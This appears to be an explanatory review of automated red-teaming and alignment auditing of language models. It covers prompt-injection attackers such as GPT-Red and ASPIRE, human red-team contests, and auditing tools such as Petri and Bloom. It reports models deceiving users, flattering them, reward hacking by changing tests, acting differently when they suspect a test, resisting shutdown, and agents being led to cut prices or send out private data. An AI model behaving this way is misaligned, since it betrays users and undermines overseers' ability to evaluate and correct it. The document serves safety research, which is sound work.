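Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a much larger set of options in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. An earlier system, WildTeaming, had collected about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 ways of presenting them, which it combined at random. Pairing one request with two ways of presenting it gives more than 8 trillion combinations, far too many to keep a separate record for each. The team, at Capital One, therefore trained a small neural network that used the results of similar combinations to estimate how likely an untried one was to succeed, and how uncertain that estimate was. The network learned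 from the judge's verdict after each attempt. The system didn't reuse combinations that had succeeded.

They tested one version that leaned toward exploring and another that leaned toward exploiting what had worked. Each made 10,000 attempts per target. The results for Llama-3-70B were:

| Selection | Success rate | Different requests among the successes | Average similarity of successful attacks |
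|---|---|---|---|
| Random (WildTeaming) | 8.8% | 864 | 0.262 |
| Exploring | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Exploiting | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The exploring version beat random selection without becoming noticeably more repetitive. The exploiting version succeeded about five times as often as random selection, but its successful attacks were more alike. The pattern was the same on the other two targets. When trained on Mistral-7B and used on Llama-3-70B without retraining, the exploiting version still succeeded in 25.4% of attempts.

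On HarmBench, the exploiting version achieved 93.4% of the goals against Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* points out that this version had up to 150 attempts at each goal and 10,000 practice attempts beforehand, and that the rivals' figures came from earlier publications.

A run of 10,000 attempts took 70 to 120 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Random selection took about as long, since running the attacker, target and judge uses most of the computing. The system's main limitation is that it recombines requests and approaches that people have already documented. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that a system like AutoDAN-Turbo, which learns from scratch, may find new ones.

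*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to explore and another to exploit. The system, built mostly at Google, looks for prompt injections in AI assistants that can read messages and take actions. The agents share a map of the routes by which outside text might lead to an unwanted action, with each route marked as, for example, untested, working or blocked. In each of eight rounds, both agents propose up to eight tests, and the results update the map.

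The exploring agent alone found 81 distinct weaknesses, and 40.0% of its tests succeeded. The exploiting agent alone had a higher success rate, 45.5%, but found only 24. Together they found 96, with a success rate of 52.4%. Replacing the pair with a single general-purpose agent lowered the success rate to 34.7%, and removing the map lowered it to zero. The drop to zero probably reflects this system's reliance on its map more than a general need for one among attackers, since Zymet and colleagues' system works without a map.

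ASPIRE also carries lessons from one run to the next, such as when to give up on a route. He et al. found that this memory raised success rates by about seven percentage points on average.

### Measuring breadth

Hu and colleagues measure an attacker's breadth in three ways. The first is coverage, the share of a policy's categories in which the attacker finds many different successful prompts within a fixed budget:

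coverage = (categories with more than N distinct successes) / (all categories)

When a test uses several languages, each category counts separately in each language. Hu and colleagues set N at a tenth of the budget, so an attacker with 10,000 attempts needs more than 1,000 distinct successes, excluding near-copies, to cover a category. A category with 900 distinct successes is therefore "uncovered," which doesn't mean that the target is safe in that category.

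The second measure is diversity. A program takes up to 1,000 successful prompts from each category, groups them by meaning and counts the topics. The diversity score is the average count.

The third measure, fidelity, is how closely the prompts resemble messages from real users. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model on real messages and used it to calculate each text's perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. They divide the perplexity of real messages by that of the attacks, so a score of 1 would mean that the attacks were as typical as real messages. This differs from fidelity to the goal, which AutoRedTeamer's relevance check is meant to test and which Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak attackers mostly lacked.

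To see how the measures affect one another, they tested attackers against Llama 3.1 8B on the 14 categories of the Llama Guard policy:

| Attacker | Categories covered | Success rate | Topics per category | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
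| Trained for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone more than doubled the success rate but reduced both diversity and fidelity. Removing similar examples from the training data restored diversity, giving 90% more topics, and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. The attacker trained for all three beat the untrained one on every measure, though it wasn't the best on any. Hu and colleagues call this result Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure could improve without another getting worse. Six rows of results can't establish that, because a combination they didn't try might do better on every measure.

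Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting training material, and fidelity when estimating how often real users will encounter a failure. They retrained the target twice to refuse earlier attacks, and each time retrained the attacker to adapt. The attacker's success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, but the number of topics hardly changed, at 306.

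Coverage doesn't show how evenly the failures are spread. Suppose two attackers each cause 100 failures in the toy shop's assistant, across the same four categories. One causes 25 in each category, while the other causes 97 in one category and a single failure in each of the rest. If one failure is enough to cover a category, both have full coverage. He and colleagues therefore also report normalized entropy:

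H = −Σ p ln p / ln K

Here p is the share of failures in a category and K is the number of categories. The first attacker scores 1 and the second about 0.12. He and colleagues grouped ASPIRE's discoveries by the harm they caused. The score was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which kept finding the same few kinds of harm.

Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage of methods rather than subjects, using a fixed list of 34 categories of prompt-injection technique. They ran their attacker in two ways against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. Refining one strong opening attack succeeded in 67.0% of the scenarios and used 20 of the 34 categories. Working through the whole list succeeded in only 42.9% but used 31 categories. Working through the list took about 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, compared with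 2.9 to 14.5 for the three rival systems once training is included.

Damianakis and Psounis's attacker works from the same list of categories used to measure its coverage, which gives it an advantage. To check for this, they labeled every system's successful attacks by their text alone, ignoring what the attacker had intended. They also compared equal numbers of successes, because a system with more successes has more chances to cover a category. With 98 successes each, their attacker still covered slightly more categories than the best rival, averaging 22.9 against 20.4. They also compared the attacks' embeddings, which don't depend on the list. Across all scenarios, the rival's attacks were as varied as their attacker's under one embedding model and more varied under another.

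Embeddings can also mislead. Beutel and colleagues found that one earlier method's attacks seemed varied by their measure but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye." Tava warns that two attacks can follow the same template and still have fairly different embeddings. Having people sort a sample of the attacks would help settle such cases, but Tava's study didn't include this.

Coverage is hardest to measure on a target that rarely fails. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, Damianakis and Psounis's attacker succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios, and those successes covered 9 of the 34 categories. The target may resist attacks in the other 25, or the attacker may have been bad at them.

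## Do automated attackers outperform people, and does training against them make models safer?

An attacker trained against a fixed target can keep using whatever worked first. In self-play, the attacker and its defenders train at the same time, so once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. OpenAI built GPT-Red this way and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the models the company releases.

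### Rewards for both sides

Suppose the toy shop trains its assistant by self-play. The assistant's task is to summarize product reviews for a customer. The attacker may edit one review, and its goal is to make the assistant end a message with a compliment about pineapples. The attacker earns a reward if the compliment appears and the failure is valid. An attempt that works by changing the customer's question instead of the review earns nothing, because a real outsider couldn't do that.

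The assistant earns a reward for leaving out the compliment and completing the summary. If it were rewarded only for leaving out the compliment, its safest strategy would be to refuse to read reviews, which would defeat every attack but make it useless to customers. The attacker would also stop improving, because if every attack failed, the results wouldn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

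Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, built the same idea into a three-level score. Their defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. If an attempt to help has a probability q of turning out unsafe, its expected reward is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

A refusal earns 0, so the defender does better on average by trying to help whenever the chance of an unsafe reply is below 50%. This discourages needless refusals, but it also favors answering when that chance is 40%. Changing the penalty for an unsafe reply from −1 to −9 would lower the threshold to 10%. A developer therefore has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one unsafe reply.

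Academic designs also differ in which models they train. In one, a single model alternates between attacking and defending in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI's version isn't zero-sum, because a defender that abandons its task loses reward without the attacker gaining any. Tan and colleagues train the judge as well, repeatedly updating the attacker, then the defender, then the judge. The judge learns from labels chosen by majority vote among several other models. The attacker gets more reward for breaking several different models and loses reward when an attack resembles its earlier successes.

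### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to find attacks on a browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). OpenAI has used successively stronger attackers to train each of its main models since GPT-5.3.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest post-training runs, the stage in which a model learns how to behave after learning from general text. GPT-Red faced a variety of defender models in simulated workplaces and applications. Each simulation had a threat model that defined what counted as a success and what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. By the end of training, it could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI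 then used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, but kept GPT-Red itself in-house.

### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of a public contest in indirect prompt injection, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

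*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Contestants saw the conversation so far, knew which action they had to cause, and controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. They could see the agent's response and try again. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message also gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

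OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts GPT-Red and the people made, or how long they had. In the original contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If GPT-Red made many more attempts per scenario, some of its lead comes from the extra attempts more than from skill. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to find failures, but it would make the two figures a poor measure of which side is the better attacker.

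OpenAI's 13% figure for people is also hard to reconcile with the original contest, where people succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest share for any model. GPT-5.1 took part too, although it joined late and received the fewest attempts. The 13% therefore seems to come from different testers, different scenarios or a different way of counting, and OpenAI doesn't explain which.

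It is also unclear whether GPT-Red and the human contestants had the same information. Gray Swan hid the models' names, so its contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. GPT-Red was trained against a set of defender models that may have included GPT-5.1 or its close relatives. OpenAI also does not specify whether GPT-Red's attacks had to stay hidden from the user.

People vary greatly in skill as attackers, so "human performance" is an imprecise standard. In Gray Swan's contest, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. One person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An automated attacker could beat the average contestant without matching that person.

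AutoRedTeamer's lead over a human-written set of tests is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The people wrote the tests in advance and couldn't adjust them to the target.

### Tests on working agents

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an Andon Labs AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practiced on a close simulation, where it could see the agent's actions. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

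This is good evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a real product. But an outsider would rarely have such a close copy of the product to practice on, and OpenAI doesn't report how much practice GPT-Red needed. No human testers attempted the same three goals, so the trial doesn't add to the comparison with people.

The other test used a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker had to make the agent send private data to an outsider in ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had instructions to attack but no special training for it. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process). Ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, but the comparison suggests that training made GPT-Red a better attacker than a recent general-purpose model with only instructions.

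Dylan Hunn, who helped create GPT-Red, called it "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" compared with a human tester. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) adds that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over several messages and of limited use for injections hidden in images. OpenAI still relies on people for both.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-Red finds kinds of attack that people don't. OpenAI credits an early version with discovering a "novel" class of direct prompt injection, but the most successful strategy in Gray Swan's contest has the same name. The contest concerned indirect injections, so the two may not be identical, but people were evidently working along similar lines. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-Red had found injections that get an agent to copy them into its own output, though only in simulations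 (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI called this type of attack new as well, but Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2024 on injections that spread from agent to agent.

### What happened to GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best released model from four months earlier. OpenAI doesn't name that model or give the two failure rates, so the rate could have fallen from 6% to 1% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

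The averages may hide weak spots. The class of attack that OpenAI called novel worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI says the same class works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the rate could still be many times the 0.05% average.

Indirect injections, the kind that an agent reading emails and web pages mostly faces, remained more of a problem. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct injections. For two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, the indirect rates were 3.32% and 2.94%.

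OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become more resistant to malicious instructions only by becoming less capable or refusing more legitimate requests. It ran general capability tests and its own tests for over-refusal. It found that normal capabilities were unaffected and concluded that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions, not more inclined to refuse. However, the announcement doesn't include scores from the over-refusal tests, so readers can't check the claim about refusals.

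GPT-Red's contribution is also hard to isolate because OpenAI compares successive models, which differ in many ways besides training against GPT-Red. A cleaner experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one without.

### Why the training attacker is an easy examiner

Suppose the toy shop's attacker always tries to get the staff discount code, "marmalade," by asking about breakfast. After enough training against this attacker, the assistant stops talking about breakfast and the attack success rate falls to zero. But the assistant has only learned to resist this attacker, and it might still reveal the code to a customer who asks for a word that rhymes with "lemonade."

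OpenAI guarded against one version of this problem by measuring GPT-Red's success in environments it had kept out of training. That tests whether resistance carries over to new settings, but only against the same attacker. GPT-Red had also finished its own training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so the 0.05% doesn't show how well GPT-Red would do after more training against the new model. Hu and colleagues' attacker, which retrained after each round of defense, kept most of its success rate. OpenAI reports that further self-play has uncovered new threats that can break existing models.

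Results for the ChatGPT version of GPT-5.6 fit this concern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) published in August, reports tests of jailbreaks that adapt over a whole conversation. Sol did about as well on them as its recent predecessors. GPT-Red is weak at conversational attacks, so training against it may have done little to help the model resist them. These results are only a hint, because OpenAI ran the safety tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings and calls the results "directional rather than definitive." Sol also resisted every attack on an established injection test, but a version of its predecessor had already done so, which shows why older tests were no longer much help.

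### Attacks from elsewhere

Public benchmarks are a better check because their prompts don't come from the model's own attacker. Tan and colleagues used several to test TriPlay-RL, which they applied to open-weight Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They started with only 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, each presented in nine ways.

Over 16 rounds of training, the largest attacker's success rate rose from 21.84% to 67.75% against Qwen3-8B and from 13% to 32% against a DeepSeek model of similar size. Over ten rounds of training the largest defender, the success rate of attacks against it fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on the benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. These attacks came from outside the training loop, so at least some of the resistance must be general. But they were fixed prompts, which can't adjust to a defender as a person or GPT-Red can.

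Tan and colleagues also tested the defenders on science questions, mathematics, coding and following instructions. The scores hardly changed, so the training didn't make the models noticeably less able. The largest drop was about two points, for the smallest model on a mathematics test. The results are weaker evidence about over-refusal, because few models, however cautious, would refuse a mathematics problem. A better test would include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

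For OpenAI's models, the best evidence so far comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI continued to train with GPT-Red but also tested Astra against attackers that had played no part in training. One of these supplied half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, and Astra refused a high share of them. OpenAI also tested Astra in conversations with attackers "quite different" from those in training. The model passed at a given number of attempts only if it avoided giving unsafe help in every one. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI considers promising evidence that the resistance is general. OpenAI built these attackers itself, so they may miss some of the same weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

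Gray Swan provided a test from outside the company, with 1,810 attacks from its contests earlier in 2026. The results for prompt injection were:

| Source of the attacks | What the percentage measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | Attempts that succeeded | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Attempts that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

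Astra's failure rate was about an eighteenth of Sol's on GPT-Red's indirect attacks and about a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's test allowed 15 attempts, but that explains little of the difference. If each attempt succeeded independently at GPT-Red's rates, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 44% for Sol and 3% for Astra, still a fourteenfold improvement. Part of the gain seems specific to GPT-Red and part seems general, but the two tests used different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't measure either part precisely.

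Some of the improvement may come from filters around the model, because OpenAI says Astra's safeguards were enabled in this test but doesn't specify whether Sol's were. The attacks also predate Astra and weren't adapted to it, so a determined attacker might do better than 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks have easily defeated defenses that once reported an attack success rate of zero.

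Astra's results on over-refusal are more informative than those for GPT-5.6. One chart shows that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. Astra's resistance to attack therefore doesn't seem to have come with more refusals in ordinary chat, though the chart doesn't isolate the effect of training against GPT-Red.

### What people are still paid to find

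AI companies still pay people to attack their models. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as the sponsors. The contest released new scenarios each week, and its rules required a human to operate each AI agent under test. Gray Swan also runs private contests, where vetted testers sometimes attack models that lack their usual safeguards.

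The prizes are for attacks on agents, which act for their users, rather than for getting a chatbot to say something forbidden. When the Arena opened in 2024, contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, according to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson. Companies have since made their models much more resistant. An attacker may now have to place text or an image on a website and wait for an agent to find it, and setting up such a test takes more technical skill.

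Some of the attacks from these contests are reused in testing. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the British and American institutes. They also found that attacks that beat resistant models worked best on other models. In their sample, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude. A few expert attacks can therefore be more useful than thousands of easy ones. The result also supports the reasoning behind self-play, since an attacker that trains only against weak defenders may learn little that works on strong ones.

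Fredrikson told Kahn that the number of people able and willing to red-team models has shrunk. Around 15,000 had joined the Arena's online community, and Gray Swan has had to work to keep them interested. If fewer skilled people take part, people will succeed less often even if models become no safer, and automated attackers will look better by comparison. The new Arena therefore has beginners' challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

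## How are the same roles used to audit a model's conduct?

An attacker tries to make a target break its rules. An auditor is also a language model that tests a target, but it sets up a whole situation and observes what the target does. Suppose a customer asks the toy shop's assistant whether a kite will arrive by Saturday, when delivery is scheduled for Monday. The assistant has no reason to refuse the question, but it can still fail by promising Saturday delivery to please the customer.

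Auditors look for failures such as deception, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy) and drastic actions that nobody requested. Tests built around forbidden requests tend to miss these failures.

In October 2025, Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool called Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions). The company had already used similar auditors on its Claude 4 models, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had used an early version of Petri to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

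### From seed instruction to scores

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a situation to test. For the toy shop, the seed might tell the auditor to play a customer who has written a clumsy birthday rhyme and see whether the assistant praises it insincerely. The tester doesn't have to write the customer's messages or build any software, because the auditor plans the scenario and fills in the details.

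The auditor next writes the target's system prompt, declares the tools the target can use and sends the first message, according to *Petri Concepts*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains Petri. In this case, the auditor might give the target a tool for printing greeting cards and then show it the rhyme. The target sees all three, the prompt, the tools and the message, but not the seed or the auditor's plan.

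The auditor simulates the tools. If the assistant orders 200 printed cards, the auditor makes up a reply, such as a confirmation number, but nothing is printed. Testing how a model would behave with access to a company's email or accounts therefore takes few resources. But the auditor has to invent replies that are believable and consistent with one another.

After each response, the auditor decides what to do next, and it can roll the conversation back to an earlier point to try something else. Suppose the target honestly says that the rhyme needs work. The auditor can return to the start and mention that the customer spent three weeks on it. Only the auditor remembers the first version. If the target now calls the rhyme perfect, the tester has learned that it gives in to a little emotional pressure.

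The audit ends when the auditor stops it or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The judge then reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 default dimensions, or on others the tester chooses, and cites specific messages as evidence. The rhyme audit might get a 7 for sycophancy and a 1 for awareness of the test.

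Some dimensions rate the audit instead of the target, such as whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and how realistic it was. Meridian Labs recommends checking these before trusting the other scores. A low sycophancy score isn't evidence that the target avoided sycophancy if the auditor didn't show it the rhyme.

### The first study

Anthropic reports that it tested 14 models on 111 seeds, although its main charts show only 13 of them. The overall score for misaligned behavior, meaning conduct at odds with what developers or users intend, ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had the highest. Every model scored below about 0.08 for deceiving the user and below about 0.04 for sycophancy.

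Those last figures are less reassuring than they look. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could plausibly draw out the behavior. Suppose the toy shop runs 100 seeds, ten of which give the assistant a chance to flatter someone. If the assistant scores 0.8 on those ten and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.08. Adding 100 seeds about delivery dates would halve the average to 0.04, although the assistant would flatter customers as much as before.

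The study also investigated whistleblowing, in which a model discloses an organization's apparent wrongdoing on its own initiative. The target worked as an agent inside a fictional organization on a routine task, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, and evidence of wrongdoing was deep in the files. Anthropic tested seven models, varying one feature of the scenario at a time.

The target's score depended heavily on how much independence the system prompt gave it. In the original scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, about 0.8, and GPT-5 the lowest, about 0.25. Without that independence, GPT-5 fell below 0.05, and every other model also had its lowest or nearly lowest score. Models were less likely to report wrongdoing if the organization's leaders weren't involved in it. Some tried to report plainly harmless things, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that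 these models may have been following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. Comparisons like these can show what a behavior depends on even when the absolute scores mean little.

Anthropic called the study "very provisional" because 111 scenarios leave out many unusual cases and the abilities of current models limited the auditors. It recommends reading the transcripts as well as tracking the scores. Outsiders can run the same seeds, which helps because Anthropic built the tool and also makes the model that ranked first.

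### When the target recognizes a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5's first place is also hard to interpret because the model often speculated about whether it was being tested. A target shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes a test, and it may then behave differently. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer in an audit than it is with real users.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a tool that returns a delivery date of February 30. Task-driven awareness comes from the situation itself, such as a toy shop's owner giving the assistant control of the company's bank account on its first day.

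Even if better simulation removes the flaws, the task itself may still be strange enough to make the model suspicious. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because the model would probably be suspicious of the same task in real use, so the test would still represent its behavior. That argument works only if the tasks in the test resemble those the model will meet in real use.

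The AISI team wanted to know whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found that the basic version of Petri often produced unrealistic scenarios, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results, so they built their own version that imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

To test the realism of the AISI simulation, researchers showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. When comparing basic Petri with the AISI version, Sonnet 4.5 picked the basic Petri transcript 74% of the time. On ordinary coding tasks, even the best model could tell the AISI simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, the models could still tell the difference, often because the stakes were unusually high.

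The team also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did this in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the team couldn't read its reasoning, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 was less aware.

### Making the scenarios more realistic

Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, addressed the problem by adding a classifier that checked each of the auditor's moves before it reached the target and sent it back for rewriting if it seemed implausible. Anthropic also revised the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Together, the two changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. The revised seeds alone reduced it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%.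 These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned a test in 30% of conversations would still do so in about 16%.

Anthropic measured only suspicions that models put into words. It expects that unspoken awareness fell too, but has no firm evidence of how much. Rates of misaligned behavior stayed about the same for most targets. Several took less unprompted initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some of them had missed the subtler opportunities, in which case their inaction isn't evidence of better conduct.

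The release also added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and a new comparison of models. Two auditors ran every seed on each target and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, because it tended to do things nobody had asked for and then misrepresent them when questioned.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They measured realism by showing a judge an audit transcript beside a real one and asking which was real. The judge picked the audit as the real one in 4.6% of pairs when the auditor invented everything, and in 32.8% when the auditor had the real material. A perfect imitation would be picked about 50% of the time.

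The main scenarios tested reward hacking, or cheating to satisfy the letter of a task, such as by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the less realistic ones. In another scenario, where the target could prevent its own shutdown, using the real material alone left the realism score near zero, rewriting the seed alone raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. The judge was more likely to misclassify real conversations as tests when they contained harmful requests, so high-stakes audits may never look entirely ordinary.

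Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs. This version separated the auditor and the target into components that testers can change independently. One result is an extension called Dish, which runs the target model inside the software that surrounds it in actual use. The target therefore gets its real system prompt and tool definitions, which the auditor would otherwise invent. Meridian Labs' *Dish* lists Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI as the coding agents it can run.

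Much of the environment is still fictional. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, the auditor makes up the results of the target's tool calls, except for those to a few planning tools. It also rewrites details that the software adds automatically, such as the name of the current folder, to match the scenario. The target could still notice an implausible file or a result that contradicts an earlier one. The realism check from Petri 2.0 is still available but is off by default.

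### From examples to rates

Petri can find a conversation in which the assistant flatters a customer, but it isn't designed to measure how often this happens. Anthropic's other auditing tool, Bloom, is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a system that starts from one behavior instead of a list of situations. A model studies the description of the behavior, and a model then writes many scenarios that might produce it. An auditor runs them and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate:

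elicitation rate = (conversations scoring 7 or more) / (all conversations)

For the toy shop, Bloom might generate 100 scenarios in which customers show the assistant a rhyme, a drawing or a homemade costume. If 12 of the conversations score at least 7 for insincere praise, the elicitation rate is 12%. The original Bloom didn't let the auditor roll back conversations, since the aim was to see what happens without steering. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, in Petri 3.0 Bloom writes the seeds and a scoring rubric, then Petri's auditor runs the conversations and its judge scores them.

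Nobody knows the true rate of most behaviors, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on models with known quirks. They used system prompts to give a model ten quirks, one at a time, and compared each version with the ordinary model. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much.

The choice of auditor had a large effect on the results. One quirk was to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the quirky model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points higher with the other auditors. Someone who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely there.

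The audit's settings can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues compared four Claude models on how often they favored their own work when asked to judge neutrally. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is identical rankings), was 0.66 across different numbers of examples given to Bloom, 0.63 across conversation lengths, and 0.38 across levels of auditor reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed.

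### What the scores depend on

Independent researchers have found the same sensitivity in Petri. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, varied the auditor and the background material it received. In some audits, the auditor could consult a real codebase. In others, it received a description of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target's performance on it. The average scores for reward hacking by Grok 4.5, with 20 audits in each cell, were:

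| Auditor | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark description and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

On the scale of 1 to 10, the same model could appear almost perfectly honest or appear to cheat habitually. Most of the increase in the last column came from the benchmark's description, which probably gave the auditor a better idea of what to test. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues instead used the reward-hacking scenarios that Kissane and colleagues had used. They found no consistent effect of either kind of material for flattery or for compliance with harmful instructions.

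The codebase result appears to conflict with that of Kissane and colleagues, who found no significant change in cheating. Scoring may explain part of the difference. On Kissane's scenarios, Slater and colleagues found that real codebases reduced cheating for three of four auditor-target pairs when judges used the ten-point scale, but the reduction was not significant with Kissane's yes-or-no grading. It is also unclear whether a codebase makes the target behave better or makes the auditor less inventive. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before starting a full study.

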